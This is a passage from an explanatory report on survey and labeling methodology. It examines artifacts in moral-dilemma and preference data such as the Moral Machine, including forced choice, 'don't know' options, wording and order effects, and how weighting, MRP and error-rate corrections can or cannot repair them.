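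Shuffling is routine in some recent datasets. For *DelegationBench* (2026), three computer science students judged 156 scenarios in which an AI agent could act, ask for permission, request missing information or refuse. Each student saw the scenarios in a different random order. When the researchers tested language models on the same scenarios, balancing the order of the four answers brought every model's probabilities closer to the students' votes. This supports balancing answer order when testing models, but the study did not compare shuffled and fixed orders for people. Three students are also too few to represent other people's views.

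People who can tick several labels on one screen may stop after the first one or two that fit, so Eckman and colleagues favor a separate yes-or-no question for each label. But some people tend to say "yes" whatever the question, and answering separate questions takes more work. In the tweet experiment, putting the labels on separate screens raised the maximum number of screens from 50 to 100. Kern and colleagues suspect that most projects use a single screen because it needs fewer clicks.

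### The dispute over "no opinion"

The obvious remedy for forced choice is to add an answer such as "treat them equally", which many people chose in the experiments on self-driving cars and kidney allocation. Survey researchers disagree much more about whether to offer "don't know".

Many survey organizations leave out a "don't know" option, following Krosnick and colleagues (2002), who analyzed face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990. According to Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, the earlier study found that the option encourages satisficing, in which people who could have worked out an opinion skip the effort. The survey then loses answers, and the remaining ones are no better. The option may also let people hide views they expect others to dislike, for example on racial integration.

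The opposing argument is that people with no opinion will guess if they must choose. The two accounts predict different effects from removing the people who pick "don't know". If those people have ordinary opinions and are saving effort, the balance between support and opposition should stay the same. If they would otherwise have guessed, the balance should move away from 50-50.

Elkjær and Wlezien tested the effect of a "don't know" option in an online survey of 4,810 Americans on eight policy questions. A random half were offered the option, and everyone could skip questions. Those with the option gave no opinion 15% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the others, so a skip button is evidently no substitute for an explicit "don't know" option. When the researchers later removed the option for some of the people who had it, one wrote that the resulting answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

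Average support for the policies was 67.3% without a "don't know" option and 58.8% with one, mostly because people who chose "don't know" no longer counted as supporters. Among those who took a side, the option moved the split only about one point further from even, which could be chance. For the sample as a whole, these results fit Krosnick's position fairly well.

The results were different for the 18% of people who got at most one of five factual questions about politics right. When they had to choose, this group split almost evenly between keeping and eliminating the estate tax, which is levied on what people leave when they die. With a "don't know" option, only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep it. Adding the option also moved this group's support by 7.2 points on abortion and 5.6 on an infrastructure bill, while the best-informed people hardly changed on any of these questions.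 But on three of the eight policies, the least-informed group did not move in the predicted direction.

Guessing may not explain the whole shift on the estate tax. Suppose half of the least-informed group had no view and guessed, while 39% of the other half favored keeping the tax. The forced result would be 0.5 × 39 + 0.5 × 50 = 44.5%, which is 5.5 points short of an even split. The difference is within the margin of error, but people without a settled view may also lean one way when pressed, as those who flipped a coin in the kidney decisions did.

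The case for "don't know" is strongest when a question needs knowledge that many respondents lack. Choosing between a child and an elderly person takes little knowledge, but choosing between two patients with unfamiliar medical histories takes more, as a question about the estate tax does. In labeling tasks, the option seems nearly harmless. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment on tweets in which fewer than 3% of labelers with a "don't know" option chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. In another project, the model did worse on the types of text where labelers marked more items as uncertain, so the marks were useful.

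Surveys should offer "don't know" and "equal" as separate answers. *Scale sensitive response behavior* lists reasons other than lack of knowledge why people choose "don't know". They may be torn or neutral and find no middle answer, misunderstand the question or the scale, or want to save effort. A survey with "don't know" but no "equal" could group many people who firmly believe in equal treatment with people who were not paying attention.

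### When forced choice is good enough

Whether a survey should let people opt out also depends on the purpose of the data. Campbell and Erdem (2018), writing about surveys of patients' choices, report that experts generally recommend an opt-out, because predictions can be wrong if people would reject both options in practice. They add that a forced choice may be enough if researchers only want to know how people trade one attribute against another.

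*Preferential abstention in conjoint experiments* (Miller and Ziegler, 2024) shows theoretically that letting people abstain can change both the size and the sign of an AMCE. In a hypothetical survey of 100 people, 40 insist on saving the young, and 60 want equal treatment but choose the old if they must. The forced-choice AMCE for the young is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. If the survey adds an "equal" answer, those 60 choose it, and the AMCE becomes 0.40 − 0 = +0.40.

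Market researchers use a compromise called dual response, in which people first choose between products and then say whether they would really buy the one they picked. Hung, Liu and colleagues found in *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis* that people applied their budget only when answering the second question, so the two answers measured different things. The format also made the researchers' estimates more precise. A moral survey could ask whom to save and then whether a car should be allowed to make that choice. However, people who have just chosen to save a child may feel committed to defending that decision.

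Researchers should ask the second question regardless of the answer to the first. Eckman and colleagues describe how respondents learn which answers trigger extra questions and start avoiding those answers, even if that means answering falsely.

### A case and a policy

Another remedy, similar to dual response, is to ask about both a particular crash and a general rule. This addresses the gap between what people choose in a dilemma and what they would want programmed into a car. Responses to the Moral Machine's sliders revealed this gap for social status.

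The sliders started at an estimate of each user's view, and a new survey should avoid this. Eckman and colleagues report the same problem in ordinary surveys, where people reminded of a previous answer tend to say it still applies. A blank scale would avoid the preset value, and asking half of the respondents about the case first and the other half about the policy first would show whether one answer influences the other.

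An extra question is easy to add, but it gives the developer two answers that may conflict. The policy answer seems to be the better guide to how people want cars programmed, while the case answer seems to be the better guide to what they would choose in a similar dilemma. The policy question cannot fully replace the cases, because someone who wants cars to save children and to save larger groups has not said what a car should do when it must choose between one child and a group of elderly people.

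### Repeated items and shorter sessions

Repeating some questions shows how often people would answer differently a second time. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, used this check when it asked annotators to mark which of 1,000 examples annoyed them. In each batch, 40 early items appeared again later under new identifiers, mixed in with the rest. The researchers used the second answers to measure drift and left them out of the main results. One annotator reported that the work changed what they noticed.

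Measuring the switching rate across a whole dataset takes few repeats. If about 15% of people switch, repeating one question for each of 1,225 people measures the rate to within two percentage points. Adding one question to a session of 13 makes it 8% longer.

Identifying which individuals are inconsistent takes far more repeated questions, because ten repeats from one person would leave a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Researchers can't avoid this repetition by screening people in advance, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the inconsistency.

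Repeating a question also won't reveal most framing effects, since people may answer a biased question the same way each time. *Who's to blame for survey instability?* reports a survey in which 1,037 people chose between political candidates, some after being primed with a topic such as age or race. The primes changed which candidates people preferred but had no significant effect on how often they switched answers when the question was repeated. A dataset therefore needs both repeated questions and varied wordings.

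Extra questions conflict with another remedy, keeping sessions short. Respondents take more shortcuts as surveys get longer, and Eckman and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelers flagged fewer tweets as hateful or offensive later in the task. The experiment could not show whether labelers had grown tired, become more skilled or got used to offensive tweets.

Collecting 13,000 answers takes 1,000 people if each answers 13 questions, but only 260 if each answers 50. Shorter sessions cost more to recruit for but include a wider range of people. They also leave less data for modeling each person, which was already a problem for the voting system. Spreading each person's questions over several days would help with fatigue, but the survey would lose people who don't come back.

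### Checking how people read the question

In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks a few people to explain how they understood a question and how they arrived at their answer. Survey teams may spend weeks or months revising questions this way, then test them on a small group before the main survey. These interviews are the most direct remedy for misunderstood wording, but the review by Tahaei and colleagues suggests that AI researchers seldom use them.

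Ten interviews cost little compared with a survey of thousands of people. They can show that people misread an icon, but not how many people do. People also can't report influences they don't notice, such as a habit of clicking the option on the left.

Survey research suggests some fixes to the Moral Machine, which put its written descriptions behind a button. Respondents rarely click on definitions, particularly when they think they understand the term, so Eckman and colleagues recommend putting necessary information in the question itself. They also recommend a reading level no higher than eighth grade. Eckman (2025) repeats this advice for labeling instructions, though Eckman and colleagues knew of no research testing it on labels.

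Translation needs a similar check in each language. The Moral Machine's translators translated the text into each language and back into English, which catches lost meaning but can miss a change of tone. If one translator uses a harsh word for "kill" and another translates it back as "kill", the English text matches the original. Two teams that translate the original separately and compare their versions are more likely to notice the harsher word.

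Researchers could go further and give each translation to a random half of the speakers. If answers to two good translations differ by five points, a five-point gap between that country and another is weak evidence of a moral difference. This doubles the translation work and doesn't catch errors that both teams make, for example when the original relies on an idea with no local equivalent. Local researchers would be well placed to spot these errors, but Tahaei and colleagues found that 11 of the 44 papers they reviewed had no author from the country being studied.

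### Quotas and random recruitment

With quotas, researchers keep recruiting until a sample has, say, the right number of older women. Quotas correct imbalances only in the characteristics that researchers choose, and they can be hard to fill. A few days into their main study, Bigman and Gray had to relax the age quota, and they ended up with 328 Americans in the oldest group instead of the 467 they needed. They then excluded 647 of their 2,999 respondents for failing an attention check. Such exclusions improve the answers but can upset the balance that the quotas created.

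A sample that matches the population overall may still represent small groups badly. Tahaei and colleagues cite two British surveys, both described as nationally representative, that put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% and 6%. The surveys did not differ in this way for the white majority.

Random recruitment goes further because it doesn't let people select themselves. In the vaccination surveys, the small panel recruited from random addresses came much closer to the official figure than the very large Facebook survey. However, the method is expensive, and invited people can still refuse. Eckman and colleagues doubt that it would work for labeling, since many people have no interest in labeling and random recruitment is becoming harder for ordinary surveys too.

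Another suggested approach to labeling is to train people with diverse examples and feedback until their backgrounds affect their answers less. This makes sense for deciding whether a photo shows a bicycle, but in a moral survey it would remove the differences that researchers are trying to record.

A cheaper option is to run an open website and put some of the same questions to a small random sample of people. The website collects enough answers to fit a model, and the random sample shows how far the website's totals are off. People who agree to take part still differ from those who decline, and researchers can only partly correct for this afterwards.

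### Time to think

Giving people more time addresses haste. Eckman and colleagues report that in ordinary web surveys, people who answered too fast slowed down when a message asked them to, and the message did not make them quit early. A time limit can also change moral answers, as it did in the November 2021 survey of car dilemmas, which is a good reason not to impose one.

There is much less evidence that extra time removes other artifacts. Philosophers showed equally large order effects whether or not they had to wait and reflect, and slow answers about kidneys were no more stable than fast ones. A delay on every question also lengthens the session, so a prompt that appears only after implausibly fast answers is easier to justify.

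### Redesigning one Moral Machine question

Suppose researchers want to know whether a self-driving car whose brakes have failed should save a girl or an elderly woman. Both are crossing where there is no signal. A redesigned survey could vary four features of the question:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Answers | the girl or the woman; the same two plus "choose at random"; those three plus "I have no opinion" |
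| Wording | every answer about a victim says "save"; every such answer says "kill" |
| Type of question | this particular crash; a rule for all self-driving cars |
| Place in the session | first; after a dilemma in which saving five people means killing one |

In the "kill" version, the random answer is "choose at random which one to kill". This wording addresses the Moral Machine team's objection that Bigman and Gray's equality answer didn't mention killing. It also specifies what the car should do, unlike "treat them equally".

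The features combine into 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions. After interviews to check that people understand the versions, the website randomly assigns 12,000 visitors, 500 to each. Because the features are crossed, as in the experiment by Reiter and colleagues, all four comparisons use data from every visitor. For example, half of the visitors see "save" and half see "kill", and both halves have the same mix of the other three features.

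For every respondent, the software also randomizes the order of the answers. In questions about a particular crash, it also randomizes which person dies if the car stays on course. The table shows how to detect each artifact from the share of respondents who save the girl, and it gives the largest margin of error to expect.

| Artifact | Comparison | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 4,000 people with two answers, 4,000 who also have "choose at random" | 2.2 points |
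| Missing "no opinion" | 4,000 people with three answers, 4,000 with four, counting only those who give an opinion | slightly over 2.2 points |
| Wording | 6,000 people who see "save", 6,000 who see "kill" | 1.8 points |
| Case or policy | 6,000 people judging one crash, 6,000 judging a rule | 1.8 points |
| Question order | 6,000 people who see the question first, 6,000 who see it second | 1.8 points |
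| Answer position | 6,000 people who see the girl listed before the woman, 6,000 who see the reverse | 1.8 points |
| Self-selection | the 12,000 visitors, 2,000 people from random addresses who get the same 24 versions | 2.4 points |

Suppose 80% of respondents save the girl and 20% save the woman when those are the only two answers. When a random choice is added as a third answer, 45% save the girl, 5% save the woman and 50% prefer the random choice. The girl loses 35 points and the woman loses 15, so about 70% of the people who prefer a random choice would save the girl if forced to choose. The girl's lead over the woman shrinks from 60 points to 40. A third of the preference for children that a model would learn from the two-answer version therefore comes from leaving out the random choice.

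The 4,000 people who were given only two answers to choose from are then asked, whichever person they saved, whether self-driving cars should make this choice by age. If far fewer than 50% object, having to choose a victim first has probably made people more willing to accept a rule based on age.

To measure stability, the researchers invite 4,000 visitors back a week later. If about 62% return and pass an attention check, as in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, that leaves about 2,500. Half answer the same version again, and half answer it with "save" and "kill" exchanged. If 15% of the first half and 25% of the second change their answers, the wording accounts for about ten points of switching. The researchers would see this effect even if equal numbers switched in each direction and the totals for "save" and "kill" were identical.

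In any other language, two independent translations would each go to a random half of the respondents. The design would still not test features that never vary, such as the certainty that somebody will die. A researcher could test that certainty by adding a version in which each person in the scenario has only a 50% chance of dying. This would bring the total to 48 versions without requiring more respondents, because each comparison would still use the same number of them.

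## What can be corrected after the data are collected?

A researcher working with a finished dataset can't add an answer option or reshuffle the questions, but can still change how much weight each answer gets and how the answers are modeled. These changes can completely remove some artifacts, but the data don't contain the information a model would need to correct others.

### Weighting to population figures

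Researchers can weight answers to match the population, as Awad and colleagues did for their American respondents. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If 75% of the people in a survey about a scarce drug are under 40, compared with 40% of the population, each of their answers gets a weight of 40/75, or about 0.53.

| Group | Share of sample | Share of population | Weight | Would save the younger patient |
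|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 75% | 40% | 0.53 | 80% |
| 40 and over | 25% | 60% | 2.40 | 60% |

Weighting lowers support for the younger patient from 75% to 68%. It also makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on a few older respondents. Here, 100 weighted answers are about as informative as 60 answers from a balanced sample.

Researchers can also apply weights to training data. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, did this by copying answers from underrepresented groups. They simulated a population in which half of the people readily call tweets offensive and half are more reluctant, then drew two thirds of the answers from the reluctant half. Those answers got a weight of 0.75 and the other half's got 1.5, so they used each of the other half's answers twice.

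Correcting the imbalance hardly affected the models' accuracy but improved their calibration (how closely a predicted probability matches the share of people who give that answer). For hate speech, a rarer label, copying did not help on the full set of tweets but helped somewhat on the tweets that divided people most. The simulation was a favorable test because the two halves differed only in the trait that Eckman and colleagues weighted by, whereas in a real survey nobody knows all the traits that matter.

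### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Weighting by several characteristics at once produces many small cells, some of them empty, as in the Moral Machine's American check. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) handles small cells in two steps. A regression first estimates the average answer in each cell, relying more on the other cells when a cell has few respondents. The researcher then averages these estimates, weighting each by its cell's share of the population.

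Si (2020), in *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, gives an approximate formula for the simplest version:

cell estimate = (cell average + δ × overall average) / (1 + δ)

δ = variance within the cell / (respondents in the cell × variance between cells)

Suppose nine of the ten respondents in a cell save the younger patient, compared with 75% of the whole sample. If the variance is 0.19 within the cell and 0.01 between cells, δ is 1.9 and the estimate is 80%. With 1,000 respondents and the same 90% support, δ would be 0.019 and the estimate would stay at about 90%. Most applications pull the estimates for small cells towards a prediction based on characteristics such as age and education, instead of towards the overall average.

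Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) can produce accurate estimates from a very unrepresentative sample. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues used it on a poll of 345,858 Xbox players before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of the sample, and the raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost. The researchers sorted players into 176,256 cells by eight characteristics. Their adjusted estimate on the day before the election was 0.6 percentage points from the result.

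Weighting helped much less in a test by the Pew Research Center. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, compared more than 30,000 online interviews with 24 figures from high-quality government surveys. The average error was 8.4 points before weighting, and no method reduced it below 6. Samples of 8,000 were barely more accurate than samples of 2,000. Adding political characteristics to the demographic ones reduced the error by 1.4 points, while using a more complex method never reduced it by more than 0.3.

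Mercer and colleagues did not test MRP, but their results may explain why it worked for the Xbox poll. The poll's MRP cells were defined partly by party, ideology and vote in the previous election, all closely tied to how people would vote. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) also lists a close relationship between the characteristics and the answers as a requirement. The personal characteristics the Moral Machine's survey recorded were only weakly related to the answers, so MRP based on them would change little.

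### Differences within every group

Both methods assume that the people in a cell who took part resemble those who didn't. Suppose instead that in both age groups of the drug survey, support for the younger patient is 10 points lower among the vast majority who never took part. True support is then about 58%. Weighting improves the estimate from 75% to 68%, but every cell is still off by 10 points, and no set of weights for these two groups can remove that error. MRP has the same problem because it estimates each cell from the same respondents. The error comes from the correlation in Meng's formula, which here exists within each cell.

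Weighting can make the estimate worse. If support is instead 10 points higher among people who didn't take part, the true figure is about 78%. The unweighted estimate of 75% is only three points off because two errors partly cancel, and weighting removes just one of them. Si shows that weighting always helps if the two errors have the same sign, or if the error it removes is more than twice as large as the one it leaves.

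*Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) notes that these methods also assume that survey responses are accurate. Even perfect weighting does not correct the answers of people who misread the question.

### Correcting for random answers

Random answers shrink an AMCE towards zero, but a researcher who knows the error rate can correct for this. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues estimate that rate by repeating a question (*Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, 2026). They reran eight published political science surveys with 3,289 people. Each person made five choices and then repeated the first, with the two options swapped left to right. On average, 77% chose the same option both times, and nobody reported noticing the repetition.

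If people choose against their preference with probability τ, the calculation from the drug example gives

share giving the same answer = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

Solving for the error rate and undoing the shrinkage gives

τ = (1 − √(2 × share giving the same answer − 1)) / 2

corrected AMCE = measured AMCE / (1 − 2τ)

If 75% of people give the same answer when a question is repeated, τ is 0.146 and the divisor is 0.71. The Moral Machine's age effect would then rise from 0.49 to 0.69, which means that younger groups would be spared in 85% of the dilemmas instead of 74.5%. With the 14% switching rate from the sacrificial dilemmas, the age effect would be 0.58. The Moral Machine didn't repeat questions, so nobody knows which figure is closer to the true effect.

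Clayton and colleagues offer a method for data without repeated questions. They take pairs of questions that the same person answered, plot how often the answers agree against the number of attributes on which the questions differ, and extend the line to zero differences. In all eight surveys, the estimate came close to the agreement rate measured directly. The method would probably be less reliable for the Moral Machine, whose dilemmas usually differ in many ways.

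The correction also assumes that everyone has a definite preference between the two options, which is doubtful for many moral questions. The next table applies the correction to the three invented populations from earlier, which all produce the same 60 to 40 split.

| Population | Measured AMCE | Same answer on a repeat | Corrected AMCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% ignore age and pick at random, 20% always save the young | 0.20 | 60% | 0.45 |
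| Everybody saves the young six times in ten | 0.20 | 52% | 1.00 |
| 60% always save the young, 40% always save the old | 0.20 | 100% | 0.20 |

The correction rightly leaves the estimate for the last population unchanged. In the first population, only 20% of people have any preference, but the correction counts indifference as error and raises the estimate of those who prefer to save the young to about 72%. This makes the distortion from the forced choice worse. In the second, the estimate becomes 100%, which is right only if the 40% of answers that did not favor the young were mistakes.

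Using a single error rate for every comparison can also make the correction wrong. Clayton and colleagues found little sign that the error rate depends on which options people compare, except in artificially extreme cases. But in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, people were about 99% stable on the easy comparisons and 86% to 88% stable on the hard ones. In one easy comparison, 99.2% of choices went to one patient, and correcting with the average error rate of about 7% would raise that patient's share to an impossible 107%. The correction is safer for an average over many comparisons, if errors are unrelated to which option people actually prefer.

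Comparing groups requires a separate error rate for each group. Suppose the age effect is 0.49 in one country and 0.42 in another, but 5% of answers are errors in the first and 15% in the second. The corrected effects are 0.54 and 0.60, so the second country has the larger effect after correction. When Clayton and colleagues corrected thousands of differences between groups in their eight surveys, about 82% grew, 12% shrank and 5% changed sign.

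### Putting the survey's features into the model

Like the pull towards inaction, a habit of clicking on the left can have its own term in a random utility model:

P(A over B) = F(score A − score B + c × side)

The variable side is 1 if patient A is on the left and −1 if A is on the right, and c measures how much respondents favor the patient on the left. After fitting the model, the researcher sets side to zero to predict the choice as if neither patient had the better position.

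In the drug example, the younger patient's fitted lead was 0.75 on the left and −0.08 on the right. With a term for the side, the lead is the midpoint, 0.34, and c is 0.42. With the side set to zero, the model predicts 58% for the younger patient. This is two points too low because the people who clicked left without reading gave no information about the patients. Repeating a question with the sides swapped would show how many people did this, and the correction for random answers would then bring the estimate back to about 60%.

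AI researchers use the same method to correct for the length of chatbot replies, which can sway both human raters and automatic judges. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes a regression that predicts an automatic judge's choices from separate terms for the model, the instruction and the difference in length. Setting the length term to zero estimates how often a model would win if its replies were as long as its rival's. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) applies a similar adjustment to human ratings, and cautions that it works only if the regression correctly models how length affects preference.

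Adjusting for a feature works only if the feature varied independently of what the researcher wants to measure. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) makes this point about length. Adjusting for length requires both short and long replies from every model, and one model in the paper wrote so much more than its starting version that its adjusted score may be wrong.

In the Moral Machine data, analysts can correct for the side of the screen and the order of the dilemmas because the software shuffled both. They can't do the same for the type of device. The site recorded whether visitors used a phone, but visitors chose their own device, so a statistical term for phone use would mix the effect of a small screen with the views of people who use phones. Analysts also can't estimate the effect of leaving out an "undecided" button, because no visitor was offered one.

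Wording raises a further problem because it may have no neutral value. A model can represent a patient as being on neither side, but no respondent read a description halfway between "save" and "kill". If the survey used both wordings, a researcher can report the prediction for each, or average them and say so.

### Models of indecision and of individuals

The indecision models of McElfresh and colleagues can also be fitted to answers from people who had to choose a patient, by making assumptions about how undecided people respond. The researchers fitted such models to 132 people in the forced-choice group, using 20 answers from each person and testing on another 20. The two best indecision models typically assigned a probability of about 63% to a person's actual answer, compared with 58% for an ordinary logistic model and 50% for a coin toss.

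Better predictions don't show that the models have recovered what people would have done if they could flip a coin. One model assumes that people flip when both patients have strong claims. It was the best fit for 22 of the 106 people who flipped coins, but for only one of the 132 who weren't given that option, although both groups answered the same sets of comparisons. Either people use this rule only when they are allowed to flip, or the assumptions about how they answer when forced to choose are wrong, and McElfresh and colleagues could not tell which. A model fitted to forced choices can therefore suggest where people were torn, but it can't substitute for including the coin flip in the survey.

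Fine-tuning a language model on human answers that include coin flips is also a partial remedy. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, this made models choose a coin flip more often, but still not reliably in the cases where indecision was appropriate.

Models of individual respondents address a different problem, the extra influence of careful people on an average. In the earlier example, two of three people favored the young but clicked at random half the time, so the average favored the old. Their random clicks gave them an error rate of 25%. Correcting for it raises the share of their choices that favor the young from 72.5% to 95%, and the average then favors the young by 0.55. But the correction requires knowing each person's error rate, which takes far more repeated questions than most surveys contain.

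Individual models can also predict badly when there is little data per person. McElfresh and colleagues fitted a model to each of 100 people who had the option to flip a coin, then predicted new answers using one of these models drawn at random. This did slightly worse than a single indecision model fitted to everyone.

Drawing a person at random keeps the disagreement in the output. If 56% of the individual models favor passengers, the combined model gives that answer 56% of the time instead of every time. A system could also report the 56%, and someone who knows that wording can shift answers by several points would then see that the majority is fragile. Neither method removes bias from the answers themselves. If left-clicking has raised support from 60% to 68%, even a perfectly calibrated model will report 68%.

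### Removing inconsistent respondents

Researchers can filter out respondents who contradicted themselves and train on the rest, which is appealing because it needs no new model. Whether this helps depends on why those respondents contradicted themselves.

In a hypothetical survey of 100 people, 40 always save the young, 20 always save the old, and 40 answer unpredictably. Asking a question twice and deleting everyone who changes their answer removes about half of the unpredictable 40, which raises support for the young from 60% to 62.5%. Those 40 may have been clicking without reading or torn between the two groups, and their answers would be identical either way. If they were clicking without reading, the deletion moves the result towards the 67% found among people who were paying attention. If they were torn, it removes 20 people who took the question seriously and makes the population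 look more decided than it is.

Repeating an easy question as well as a hard one would help to distinguish careless raters, who should contradict themselves on both, from raters with mixed views, who should waver only on the hard one. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persisted among raters who were consistent on unambiguous items, which suggests that a filter based only on difficult items would remove many attentive people.

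Ghafouri and colleagues would discard or downweight answers from people with no view, but keep views formed on the spot as weak evidence. It is easy to tell the two apart for a greeting, but much harder for a moral dilemma.

Filtering flipped the majority's verdict on nearly a fifth of the prompts in their harm ratings, but they did not test its effect on reward models. A fair test would be to train one reward model on all the ratings and another on the filtered ones, then compare both against new ratings from a full range of people. Testing on filtered ratings would favor the model trained on them, because consistent answers are easier to predict.

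Until someone runs that test, giving inconsistent respondents less weight is safer than deleting them, and keeping the original ratings lets others undo the decision.

### Which artifacts can be repaired

| Artifact | Repair | Correctable afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Too many people from a recorded group | Weighting or MRP | Fully, if those who took part resemble the rest of their group |
| Self-selection within every group | None from the survey alone | No |
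| Random slips | Error rate from repeated questions | Fully, if people have definite preferences and errors are unrelated to them |
| Habit of clicking on one side | Term for the side, plus the error rate | Fully if the sides were shuffled, otherwise no |
| Influence of earlier questions | Term for the order, or only first answers | Partly, if the order was shuffled |
| Wording | Term for the version | Partly if there were several versions, otherwise no |
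| No "equal" or "undecided" answer | Indecision model | Partly at best, and only by assuming how undecided people choose |
| Answers from people with no settled view | Filtering or lower weights | Partly, with a risk of losing people with mixed views |
| A question that means different things in different countries | Dropping items that work differently | Partly if there were several related questions, otherwise no |
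| A feature that never varied, such as certain death | None | No |
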